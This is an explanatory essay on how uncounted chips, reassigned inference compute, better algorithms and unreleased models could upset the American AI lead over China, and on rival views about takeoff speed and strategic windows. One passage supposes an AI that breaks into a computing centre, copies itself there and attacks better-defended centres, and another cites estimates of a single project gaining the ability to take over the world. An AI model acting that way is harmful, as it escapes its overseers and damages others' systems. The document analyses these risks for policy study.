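# How hidden computing power and sudden algorithmic advances could upset an AI lead

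## What a lead, an overhang and a strategic window are

An AI lead is how far one laboratory or country is ahead of another in what its AI systems can do. People usually express it as the number of months the side behind would need to catch up. Nobody can measure it directly, so governments, investors and rival companies infer it from chips, data centres, released models and test scores. Most of them have the United States and China in mind. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *AI chips* data that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead looks comfortable on those figures, but it would be less so if China had chips that nobody had counted, a better method of using them, or a strong model that it had not shown to anyone.

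### Training, running and the chips that do both

A large AI model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a laboratory runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts these a little at a time to reduce its errors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its remaining error, the "pretraining loss", measures how well it can compress text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and serve as an assistant.

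Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computation for every answer. A single training run needs far more than a single answer does, but there are so many users that inference takes up most AI computing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training and inference use the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI restraint between rival countries, assumes that compute serving customers is not available for research, but that its owner can move it from one use to the other.

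AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and engineers rate chips by operations per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's ...* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e.

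Running models also depends on memory and the links between chips, which the H100e leaves out. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of who owns the chips can also differ a good deal from a count of who trains on them, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and much of what Google owns is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

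H100e measures a fleet's speed. Multiplying that speed by the running time gives the size of a training run in operations. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^26 operations. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

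### Why compute became the yardstick

Compute, meaning this computing work or the chips that do it, became the usual measure of AI power because more of it has consistently produced more capable models, and because it is much easier to observe and withhold than the other ingredients. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names four properties of compute: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can deny it to buyers, anyone can count it, and very few firms make it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most complex machines for making them. An algorithm or a trained model, by contrast, is an idea or a file that can be copied for almost nothing. So when the United States set out to slow Chinese AI, it restricted chips and chipmaking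 equipment, with broad controls on advanced AI chips from October 2022.

Training compute is a less reliable proxy for capability than it used to be. When European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the compute in a training run, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists developments that have since weakened this link, including reinforcement learning after pretraining, machine-written training data, and distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, now defunct, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had yet crossed. In 2026, that threshold would have missed much of the frontier. The Chinese technology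 outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than the threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art.

### Effective compute

What those models had instead was better method. Researchers combine the two ingredients in a quantity called effective compute:

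E = C × A

Here C is the physical training compute, in operations. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a fixed reference method with A = 1. E is then the number of operations a laboratory using the reference method would need to train an equally good model.

Suppose a leading laboratory trains with 10^26 operations and a method twice as efficient as the reference, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^26. A follower uses the same method on 2 × 10^25 operations and reaches 4 × 10^25, a fifth of the leader's. If the follower then learns a method ten times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10^26, equal to the leader's. It needs no new chips to do this, so a satellite photograph of its data centre would show no change.

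*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though this central estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the follower would need roughly eleven months of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up for its fivefold compute deficit, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

Gains from better algorithms can be as large as gains from better hardware. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. In AI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied the hardware and algorithmic gains and estimated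 that the effective compute behind the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018.

The formula simplifies effective compute in two ways. First, effective compute is always relative to some test of performance, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that this makes it harder to measure than physical compute, because a method may look four times as efficient on one test and less so on another. Second, A can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces it with a function f(C), the gain at a given scale, such that the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old one does with C. The simple product works if f is constant, but if f grows with C, the gain is scale-dependent and the same discovery is worth more to whoever has more chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, gives a hypothetical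 example in which an innovation saves a factor of two on a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten on one with 10^15. A follower with few chips would gain little from such an innovation, and publishing it might greatly help a rival with more chips.

### Spare hardware, spare method and unseen models

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from July 2018, uses the term for a situation in which plenty of hardware already exists when someone first writes the software for powerful AI, and the hardware's owners can switch it to running that software at once. One powerful system would then quickly become many. If instead the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI stays expensive and rare.

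That definition concerns running AI. Other writers use the term for training, and Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found colleagues using it in several incompatible senses. He suggested as a standard meaning the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly become larger. A compute overhang, defined broadly enough to cover both running and training, is existing hardware that someone could use for much stronger AI as soon as they choose to or learn how. In the example above, the follower has an overhang if it owns five times as many chips as it used in its training run. It could then raise C to 10^26 and match the leader with its existing method.

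An algorithmic overhang is an available but unused improvement in method that would make existing hardware yield much more. The follower has one from the day it could adopt the tenfold method until the day it does. The line between a hardware overhang and an algorithmic one is not sharp, because how much hardware is "enough" depends on the method. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post observed that very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about sufficient hardware is meaningful only if it specifies what methods people are likely to find.

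A laboratory with an unreleased model has already spent the compute and applied the method. It can use the model whenever it decides to, and may already be doing so internally, whereas a laboratory with spare chips or a spare method still has to complete a training run, which may fail. While the model is unreleased, the public's estimate of the laboratory's capabilities is out of date. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's own charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December, and that the last of them scored well above its best public model.

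### From the whole world to rivals

The idea of an overhang began as a question about humanity in general. In an October 2010 talk, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman asked what would be holding AI back just before the first human-level system appeared. If the obstacle was hardware, that system would need nearly all the computing power its makers could afford, leaving little for further copies, and the growth of hardware would limit progress afterwards. If the obstacle was software, hardware would have kept improving while researchers looked for the missing insight, so when they found it they could immediately run many copies, or fast ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one, and more dangerous, because few people would have prepared for it.

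Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term "overhang" to a wider audience in a discussion of how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. In a LessWrong reading group on that chapter, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant thought that any overhang had probably been used up already and was in any case a one-off event. These arguments applied regardless of who owned the hardware.

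GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, raised the question of who owned the overhang. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones (2020) estimated that the compute for training it cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them, he argued, could pay for a project a hundred times larger, perhaps within months. A commenter asked what had stopped Google, where GPT-3's underlying design originated, from already training such models in secret. Another replied that Google and DeepMind had no such models because they did not believe that scale alone would work, and that OpenAI's competitors lacked conviction. If this was right, the overhang was real but would stay unused until its owners changed their minds, and such a change would be hard to detect by counting their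 chips.

Discussion later moved from firms to states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how to measure the American lead over China, and whether the difference in compute will preserve that lead, given that a major algorithmic breakthrough could interrupt it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, so a state that restricts a rival's hardware may also slow the rival's algorithmic progress.

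### Leads and windows

The time a lead provides depends on more than its length. Gan distinguishes the capability gap, which is the distance between the two sides; the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now; and the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to close the gap if the leader stopped. In his main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because 81% of its progress at the outset comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months. These results come from a model with assumed inputs and are not estimates for China. They do show why uncounted hardware would matter, because two followers with equally good models, both six months behind, could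 need very different amounts of time to catch up.

Gan defines a country's response window as the time it has to act on a rival's secret advance. When the follower makes the advance, he calculates the leader's window as the follower's catch-up time minus the delay before the leader's response takes effect. The window can shrink even when the models don't improve. In a scenario where both sides pause but chips keep accumulating, the follower's catch-up time falls over two years from 12 months to 5.74.

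A strategic window is a period in which a state *believes* that acting now will serve it better than acting later. The action may be as mild as a new export control or a crash programme of data-centre building, or as extreme as a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Strategists distinguish this from a pre-emptive attack, which is meant to forestall a blow that seems imminent. A government that thought it was a year ahead, and then received a report of a large hidden stock of chips, might conclude that its position would never be as good again, even if the report was false.

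### Three views of the danger

On one view, a rival could take the lead without warning, because chips, methods and finished models can all be hidden. A second view is that leads change slowly and visibly, because strong models take a lot of hardware and many months of work, and good ideas spread. A third view is that beliefs about the lead matter more than the lead itself, because governments act on their estimates even when those estimates are wrong.

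Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many chips China has obtained through smuggling, stockpiling, its own factories and rented data centres abroad, and how quickly anyone could use spare chips to build a stronger model. It is also about how large advances in method are and whether a side with little compute can use them. Other open questions are what laboratories are keeping secret, how far off a published estimate of the lead may be, and whether a slowdown would lead to a later jump. The most useful evidence for judging the third view is how governments and markets reacted when a lead suddenly looked smaller than they had thought.

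## The case that a rival could leap ahead without warning

People who fear a sudden leap think a rival could improve greatly while its visible chips, data centres and test scores hardly changed. In their view, an estimate that China is six months behind describes only what China has shown, and Chinese officials should be just as wary of what they know about American laboratories. People who hold this view see four main routes to such a leap, and a government could take several at once.

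### Hidden chips in one training run

A state hiding computing power would collect chips through intermediaries, or quietly keep some of its own production, and spread them over sites that attract no attention. It would then link them all for a few months to train one model. Published counts of its chips would stay flat, so analysts would underestimate the largest training run it could carry out.

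*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates how much computing power could be hidden. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Analysts could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which the survey uses as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. According to the survey, a secret site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out. Running at a third of its peak speed for 116 days, such a site would perform more than 3 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

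Electricity use may not expose a hidden AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a state could divide the chips among existing data centres, about 500 of which have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Chips' energy efficiency also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same computation needs only a quarter of the power. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for suspicious buildings, though this would do little about chips that have already disappeared.

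### Chips taken from customers

A company with millions of users can move some of its chips from serving customers to research. This increases its research computing power without adding chips or data centres. Users might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, but high demand could equally cause these.

The researchers could use these chips for training, or to run AI systems that do research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such a workforce could be. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. A model produces about 5 × 10^5 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible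 error of about a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

The estimate assumes that models will be as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, but GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Also, 20 million researchers would not be 20 million times as productive as one, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for results. But even a small fraction of that workforce would be a large addition to a laboratory's staff.

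*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter inside a data centre can usually show whether chips are training AI or serving customers, but a rival government is unlikely to have a meter there. Even a meter might not help much if the chips were running AI systems as researchers, because that is inference, as serving customers is.

### A new method on the same machines

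A better method can leave the size of the training run and its electricity use unchanged. New hardware takes years to manufacture and install, but Chan and colleagues note that a laboratory can use improved AI systems for further research almost immediately.

The case that a rival could leap ahead without warning is stronger if it assumes that AI does the research, so that many improvements follow one another at increasing speed. A single breakthrough is a weak basis for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that sudden large improvements in algorithms were rare but could not be ruled out, and added that developers might need a long time to adapt a conceptual breakthrough to their hardware and software.

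Chan and colleagues describe this feedback with an equation for software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research effort, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is assumed to rise in proportion to A, the quality of the software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster.

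Estimates for three areas of AI research give average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months and make the software 512 times as good. An outsider who assumed that every doubling would take 4.5 months would expect it to be about 14 times as good by then.

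These estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for the ratio λ/β extends below 1, where progress would slow down, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of progress separately: AI learning to do more research tasks, and AI needing less compute for the tasks it can already do. With human staff and chips held fixed, progress accelerates on its own in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the speed of the second kind of progress. Much of the evidence on such questions is inside the companies, so a foreign government could miss the start of the acceleration even if it knew what to look for.

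### A finished model held back

A laboratory can also finish a much stronger model and keep selling the old one, so its public test scores stay flat. Chan and colleagues observe that companies use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research "without external visibility". In the months before release, the laboratory might build a successor, or its government might use the model to search for weaknesses in another country's networks. Everyone else would first see the leap when the model was released or used in an attack.

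This route leaves the least time to respond because the training is already over, whereas a government that discovers a hidden cluster halfway through a run could still try to interrupt it.

### How modest gains multiply

A rival could leap ahead without keeping a very large secret. A state's effective compute is its number of chips multiplied by the share it gives to the project and by the efficiency of its algorithms, so errors in estimating these quantities also multiply.

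Suppose that analysts believe a state has 100,000 chips, uses a fifth of them for its main training run and has an ordinary method. In fact it has half as many chips again, uses twice the share and has a method twice as efficient:

| | What analysts believe | What is true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 150,000 | × 1.5 |
| Share used for the run | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Efficiency of the method | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
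| Effective size of the run, in chips | 20,000 | 120,000 | × 6 |

Together, these errors multiply to a factor of six (1.5 × 2 × 2), though an analyst who checked the numbers one at a time might find each error tolerable. A follower that seemed to have a fifth of the leader's effective compute would actually have 20% more than the leader. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of ordinary algorithmic progress also provides about a sixfold gain.

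Analysts could just as easily overestimate a rival. One with fewer chips, a smaller share and a worse method than they believe would be six times weaker than it looked. The errors could also partly cancel out. But a government that hides its chips has the same reasons to hide its methods and how it plans to use the chips, so analysts might well underestimate several of these factors at once.

The factors can also strengthen one another. If an algorithmic improvement helps more at larger scale, uncounted chips also increase its benefit. Better algorithms help with running models as well as training them, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) multiplies the quality of algorithms by the compute available for inference. A laboratory that doubles both has four times as much AI labour for research, which it can use to improve the algorithms again.

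*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if AI research becomes self-accelerating, effective training compute could grow a trillionfold in a decade. Multiplying this by the growth in inference compute would give a total increase of 10^16, or about fortyfold every year. The paper argues that there is room for this growth because language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do. That gap shows that a better way of learning exists, but gives little indication of how soon anyone will find it.

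### The wonder weapon

A leap matters most if the side that makes it can use it before others catch up. Mitre (2025) raised this possibility with senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony based on a paper he had written with Joel Predd for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. He asked them to imagine a leading laboratory announcing that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones, "at the touch of a button", and asked what the government would do.

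Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The first of Mitre's five problems is that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its first strike would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Because such a weapon would be software, its owner would not need to build a factory or move an army before using it, and intelligence agencies are used to watching for those preparations.

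*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress accelerated sharply. In those months, one side might go from roughly human-level systems to much better ones. Chan and colleagues likewise think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.

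Despite the phrase "wonder weapon," Mitre said only that AGI *might* have this effect. His second problem gives a reason to doubt it, since adopting a technology well has mattered more in the history of military innovation than inventing it first.

### Planning for a surprise that nobody can date

Governments may have reason to prepare for a sudden leap even if they consider one unlikely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) begin with events that overturned the plans of American presidents: the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They write that officials could see many of the underlying trends beforehand, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take and had to improvise. AI could be more disruptive still, and nobody can know its exact course. Chorev and Predd therefore want leaders to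 be ready to change strategy within the decade, whether or not those leaders expect much from AI.

Mitre suggests planning for a case in which there is "technological surprise, and the Chinese get ahead". In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the think tank Center for a New American Security doubts that such a moment would be easy to recognise, since AGI might arrive gradually or unseen. It recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and wants the government to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

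If warning is so uncertain, it makes sense to invest in measures that work without it. RAND has proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would develop defences against AI-enabled weapons and make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. The strategy does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

### What would have to be true

Even a small chance of a very damaging surprise is enough to justify preparing for one, but it is harder to show that a rival could overtake the leader unseen.

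The hardware routes work only if a state has enough uncounted or reassignable chips to make a difference, can make them work together, and can finish before the other side notices and responds. Chan and colleagues say large training runs can take three months or more, which is a long time to hide thousands of chips and the people running them. A held-back model avoids that problem only if its owner also kept the training secret, or if outsiders saw the training but misjudged the result.

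To leap ahead through better methods, a follower needs a large improvement that works on the chips it has and does not leak to the leader. If AI systems are to produce that improvement, they must overcome the shortage of compute for experiments and handle the research tasks they still do badly. The sixfold gain in the example also requires several favourable errors at the same time.

Even then, the new leader would have to turn better AI into power before its rival caught up. CNAS argues that this would not happen automatically, because AGI would have to perform specific useful tasks at an acceptable cost. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants' views on this affected the response they wanted. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American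 company claimed to have reached it already. They had more warning than a hidden leap would give, but still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

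## The case that leads change slowly and visibly

People who expect leads to change slowly accept that a rival can hide chips, methods or a finished model, but doubt that these would let it overtake the leader before anyone noticed. In their view, AI improves through many small steps, and competing developers want customers to know about most of them. Revenue from better models also pays for data centres, which take years to build. China would also have to catch up from a much smaller stock of chips, and it would gain less from methods whose benefits grow with computing power.

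This view grew out of an older debate about "takeoff", the transition from AI of modest ability to AI far more capable than people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side from the economist Robin Hanson to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who revisited Hanson's arguments in 2018 and added new ones. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Either would be far faster than today's growth, and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* remarks that a "slow takeoff" can be fast. Gradualists claim only that there would be some warning before it happened.

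### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI before anyone builds that AI, because the worse version is easier to build. The worse version would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military strength. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

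A comment in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among people working on AI safety, applies this reasoning to spare hardware. If an AI becomes very capable by exploiting an overhang, another AI with somewhat worse algorithms, or with less or poorer training data, will have exploited the same overhang a little earlier and reached a somewhat lower level of capability. Progress would be fast while developers learned to use the spare chips, but AI would still pass through the intermediate levels of capability.

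A reply in the thread points out a gap in this argument. If the hardware was idle because one idea was missing, an earlier AI without that idea could do little with the hardware, and an earlier AI that had it would itself have been the sudden jump. The argument therefore depends on whether important methods arrive all at once or in pieces. Christiano sees no reason to expect a single missing ingredient. He thinks the best argument against his view is that humans are vastly better at technology than chimpanzees, though their brains are only about three times as large. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as they can.

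The argument is also weaker for idle chips than for gradually improving methods. A state with spare chips could use all of them for its next training run, skipping intermediate sizes. It would probably train smaller test models first, since a failed run would waste months, but it would have no reason to show them to anyone.

Some dangers appear only past a threshold, even if the capability behind them grows smoothly. The thread's example is an AI that breaks into a computing centre, copies itself there and uses the extra capacity to attack better-defended centres. Defenders would stop it early if it were below a certain level of skill, but past that level each success would make the next easier. One participant answered that slightly weaker systems would already have exploited the easiest targets. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, and the "wonder weapon"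 that Mitre described to senators would have to be another.

### If the earlier systems are secret

The slightly worse systems that come before a more advanced one give warning only if outsiders can see them. When many developers compete in the open, these intermediate versions are on the market as rival products, but a single developer working in secret may keep them all inside its laboratory. Its progress would then seem sudden to outsiders even though its own staff saw it happen gradually.

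Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance at 30% or more that a single project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress was gradual. In his model, projects either publish their innovations, which everyone can then build on, or hoard them for their own use. The project with the largest hoard has the most to build on, so it pulls further ahead even though its rivals together discover more. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and live on money from investors or governments. Spies might not close the gap in time, since the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

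He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader and follower are like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps the follower, the gap in time shrinks.

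Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the follower is a year behind. Public research then speeds up until the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, while the leader's private work widens the gap to 150. The follower is now less than two months behind, which is reassuring if the gap in time is what matters. But a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate others would depend on the gap in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If it does, the leader's position has improved.

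In this model, secrecy on all sides would mostly preserve the existing order. A follower has a better chance if the leader publishes and the follower does not, because it then has all the leader's ideas as well as its own. It is therefore doubtful how far the "slightly worse system" argument applies to a rivalry between states. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He thought smaller entities, such as companies, were unlikely to do so.

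### What happened with other technologies

If stored-up progress tended to come out all at once, the history of other technologies should contain examples. An outside event, such as a war or a ban, would stop a technology's progress while an important ingredient kept improving, and the technology would then catch up quickly. A search of several hundred graphs found one partial example and no clear one. The graphs came from 21 historical case studies and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a product's cost and output over time.

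The partial example is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and largely stayed stalled until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but they weren't widely available to private buyers until after 1958. The 1963 record began two years of very rapid progress, though not quite enough to return to the old trend before progress stalled again. Few people were spending much on the problem, and if the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

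Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with steady growth, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three changes at once to work. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Neither is an example of progress building up behind an outside obstacle. Both still matter for an AI lead, because a follower that found a much better method could produce a similar burst without any earlier pause.

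Other candidates for a sudden jump after a restriction is lifted are weaker. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, so there is no sign that 13 years of industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper, though there are no good cost figures to check this. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper to build. A full return to the 1960s trend would make them about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

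Critics of this negative result have pointed to warships. The Washington Naval Conference stopped the building of new battleship fleets after the First World War, but aircraft and carrier design kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier. By 1945 its carrier force was about eight times as large, counting an escort carrier as three-tenths of a fleet carrier. The critics argue that this pace of building was a strategic surprise that Japan's plans could not cope with. Others answered that America built so many carriers because it was at war. Some of the tonnage figures that might settle the question seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. In any case, the surprise was how fast known shipyards could work over four years, not the existence of a hidden fleet.

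A different objection is that AI depends on computing power more directly than most technologies depend on any one ingredient. Deep-learning researchers have often beaten records quickly just by trying algorithms that new hardware made practical. Training also divides well among many chips. Spare chips might therefore lead to better AI more easily than spare jet engines led to faster cars.

The historical record is some evidence against large jumps, but it is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. Outside interruptions are rare, so only a few cases test the idea. The graphs also track whole technologies rather than the rivals developing them, and the world's best AI could improve quite smoothly while one country went from second place to first.

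### How a lead can pay for its own growth

Even without secrecy, a leader may be hard to overtake because its advantage earns money. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two economies whose AI can do any work that people do, one with a head start of between three months and two years. Better AI is put to more uses, experience from use improves the AI, and higher income buys more hardware. The lead becomes durable if this feedback is stronger than the follower's efforts to catch up by copying and investing.

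The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI (q), in how widely they use it (u), in hardware (h) and in income (y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the head start ends, and with Sytsma's symbols simplified, the gaps change as follows:

dq/dt = −a·q + b·min(u, h)

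du/dt = −c·u + e·q − t·max(u − h, 0)

dh/dt = −g·h + m·y

The rates a, c and g measure how fast the gaps close as ideas spread and the follower invests. At a rate of 0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The strength of learning from use is b, the strength of the extra use that better AI attracts is e, and the effect of higher income on hardware is m. The term with t slows the spread of AI when there are too few chips to run it.

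If hardware is plentiful and a and c are positive, the lead fades when a × c is larger than b × e, because each pass through the loop from quality to use and back shrinks it. If b × e is larger, even a tiny lead grows. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the loop runs through income and chips instead, and the lead fades if a × (g − m) is larger than b × m. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but it cannot stop a lead that already reinforces itself through quality and use.

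In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a, c and g are all 0.15, b is 0.2, e is 0.4 and m is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead grows, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With scarce hardware it fades, because 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 is more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. It fades slowly, eventually halving about every thirty years.

If AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, *a* becomes negative and the quality gap widens by itself. Nobody knows the real input values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made that outcome more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the remaining runs, the lead grew slowly, leaving the leader about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

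These shares depend heavily on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Sytsma varied *a* from 0.30 down to −0.50, so in roughly five-eighths of the runs the quality gap widened by itself from the start, and the lead could not fade. In the other runs, the lead faded slightly more than half the time. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 had a self-widening quality gap, and nearly all of the other 82 got there through hardware bought with higher income. In this model, ordinary business success can entrench a lead but seldom produces overwhelming dominance.

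The process is at least slow enough to watch. With self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, and longer without it. Sytsma recommends monitoring how fast AI spreads through an economy and how much of the economy's income goes into hardware, which are both hard to conceal. Waiting for certainty would hurt the follower. In one test, the follower acted only once the leader was five times as rich, using medium-strength measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of runs without self-improving AI, but only 6% of runs with it.

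Sytsma's model is a poor guide to sudden leaps because it assumes smooth innovation with no chance breakthroughs. For simplicity, it also omits any direct effect of hardware on AI quality, so chips improve AI only by serving users. Under that assumption, a hidden cluster would be almost worthless, since it would have no customers to earn money or learn from. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where a state secretly trains a stronger AI on such a cluster.

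## The case that beliefs about a lead matter more than the lead

A government's estimate of a rival's AI can change overnight without any change in the AI. On the third view, the danger comes from these changes in belief, and a real breakthrough would provoke no response as long as nobody noticed it.

Karl Mueller, a researcher at RAND, argues that a state might attack because it feared that a rival was about to build an AI that could disarm a nuclear power, even if no AI could ever do so. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

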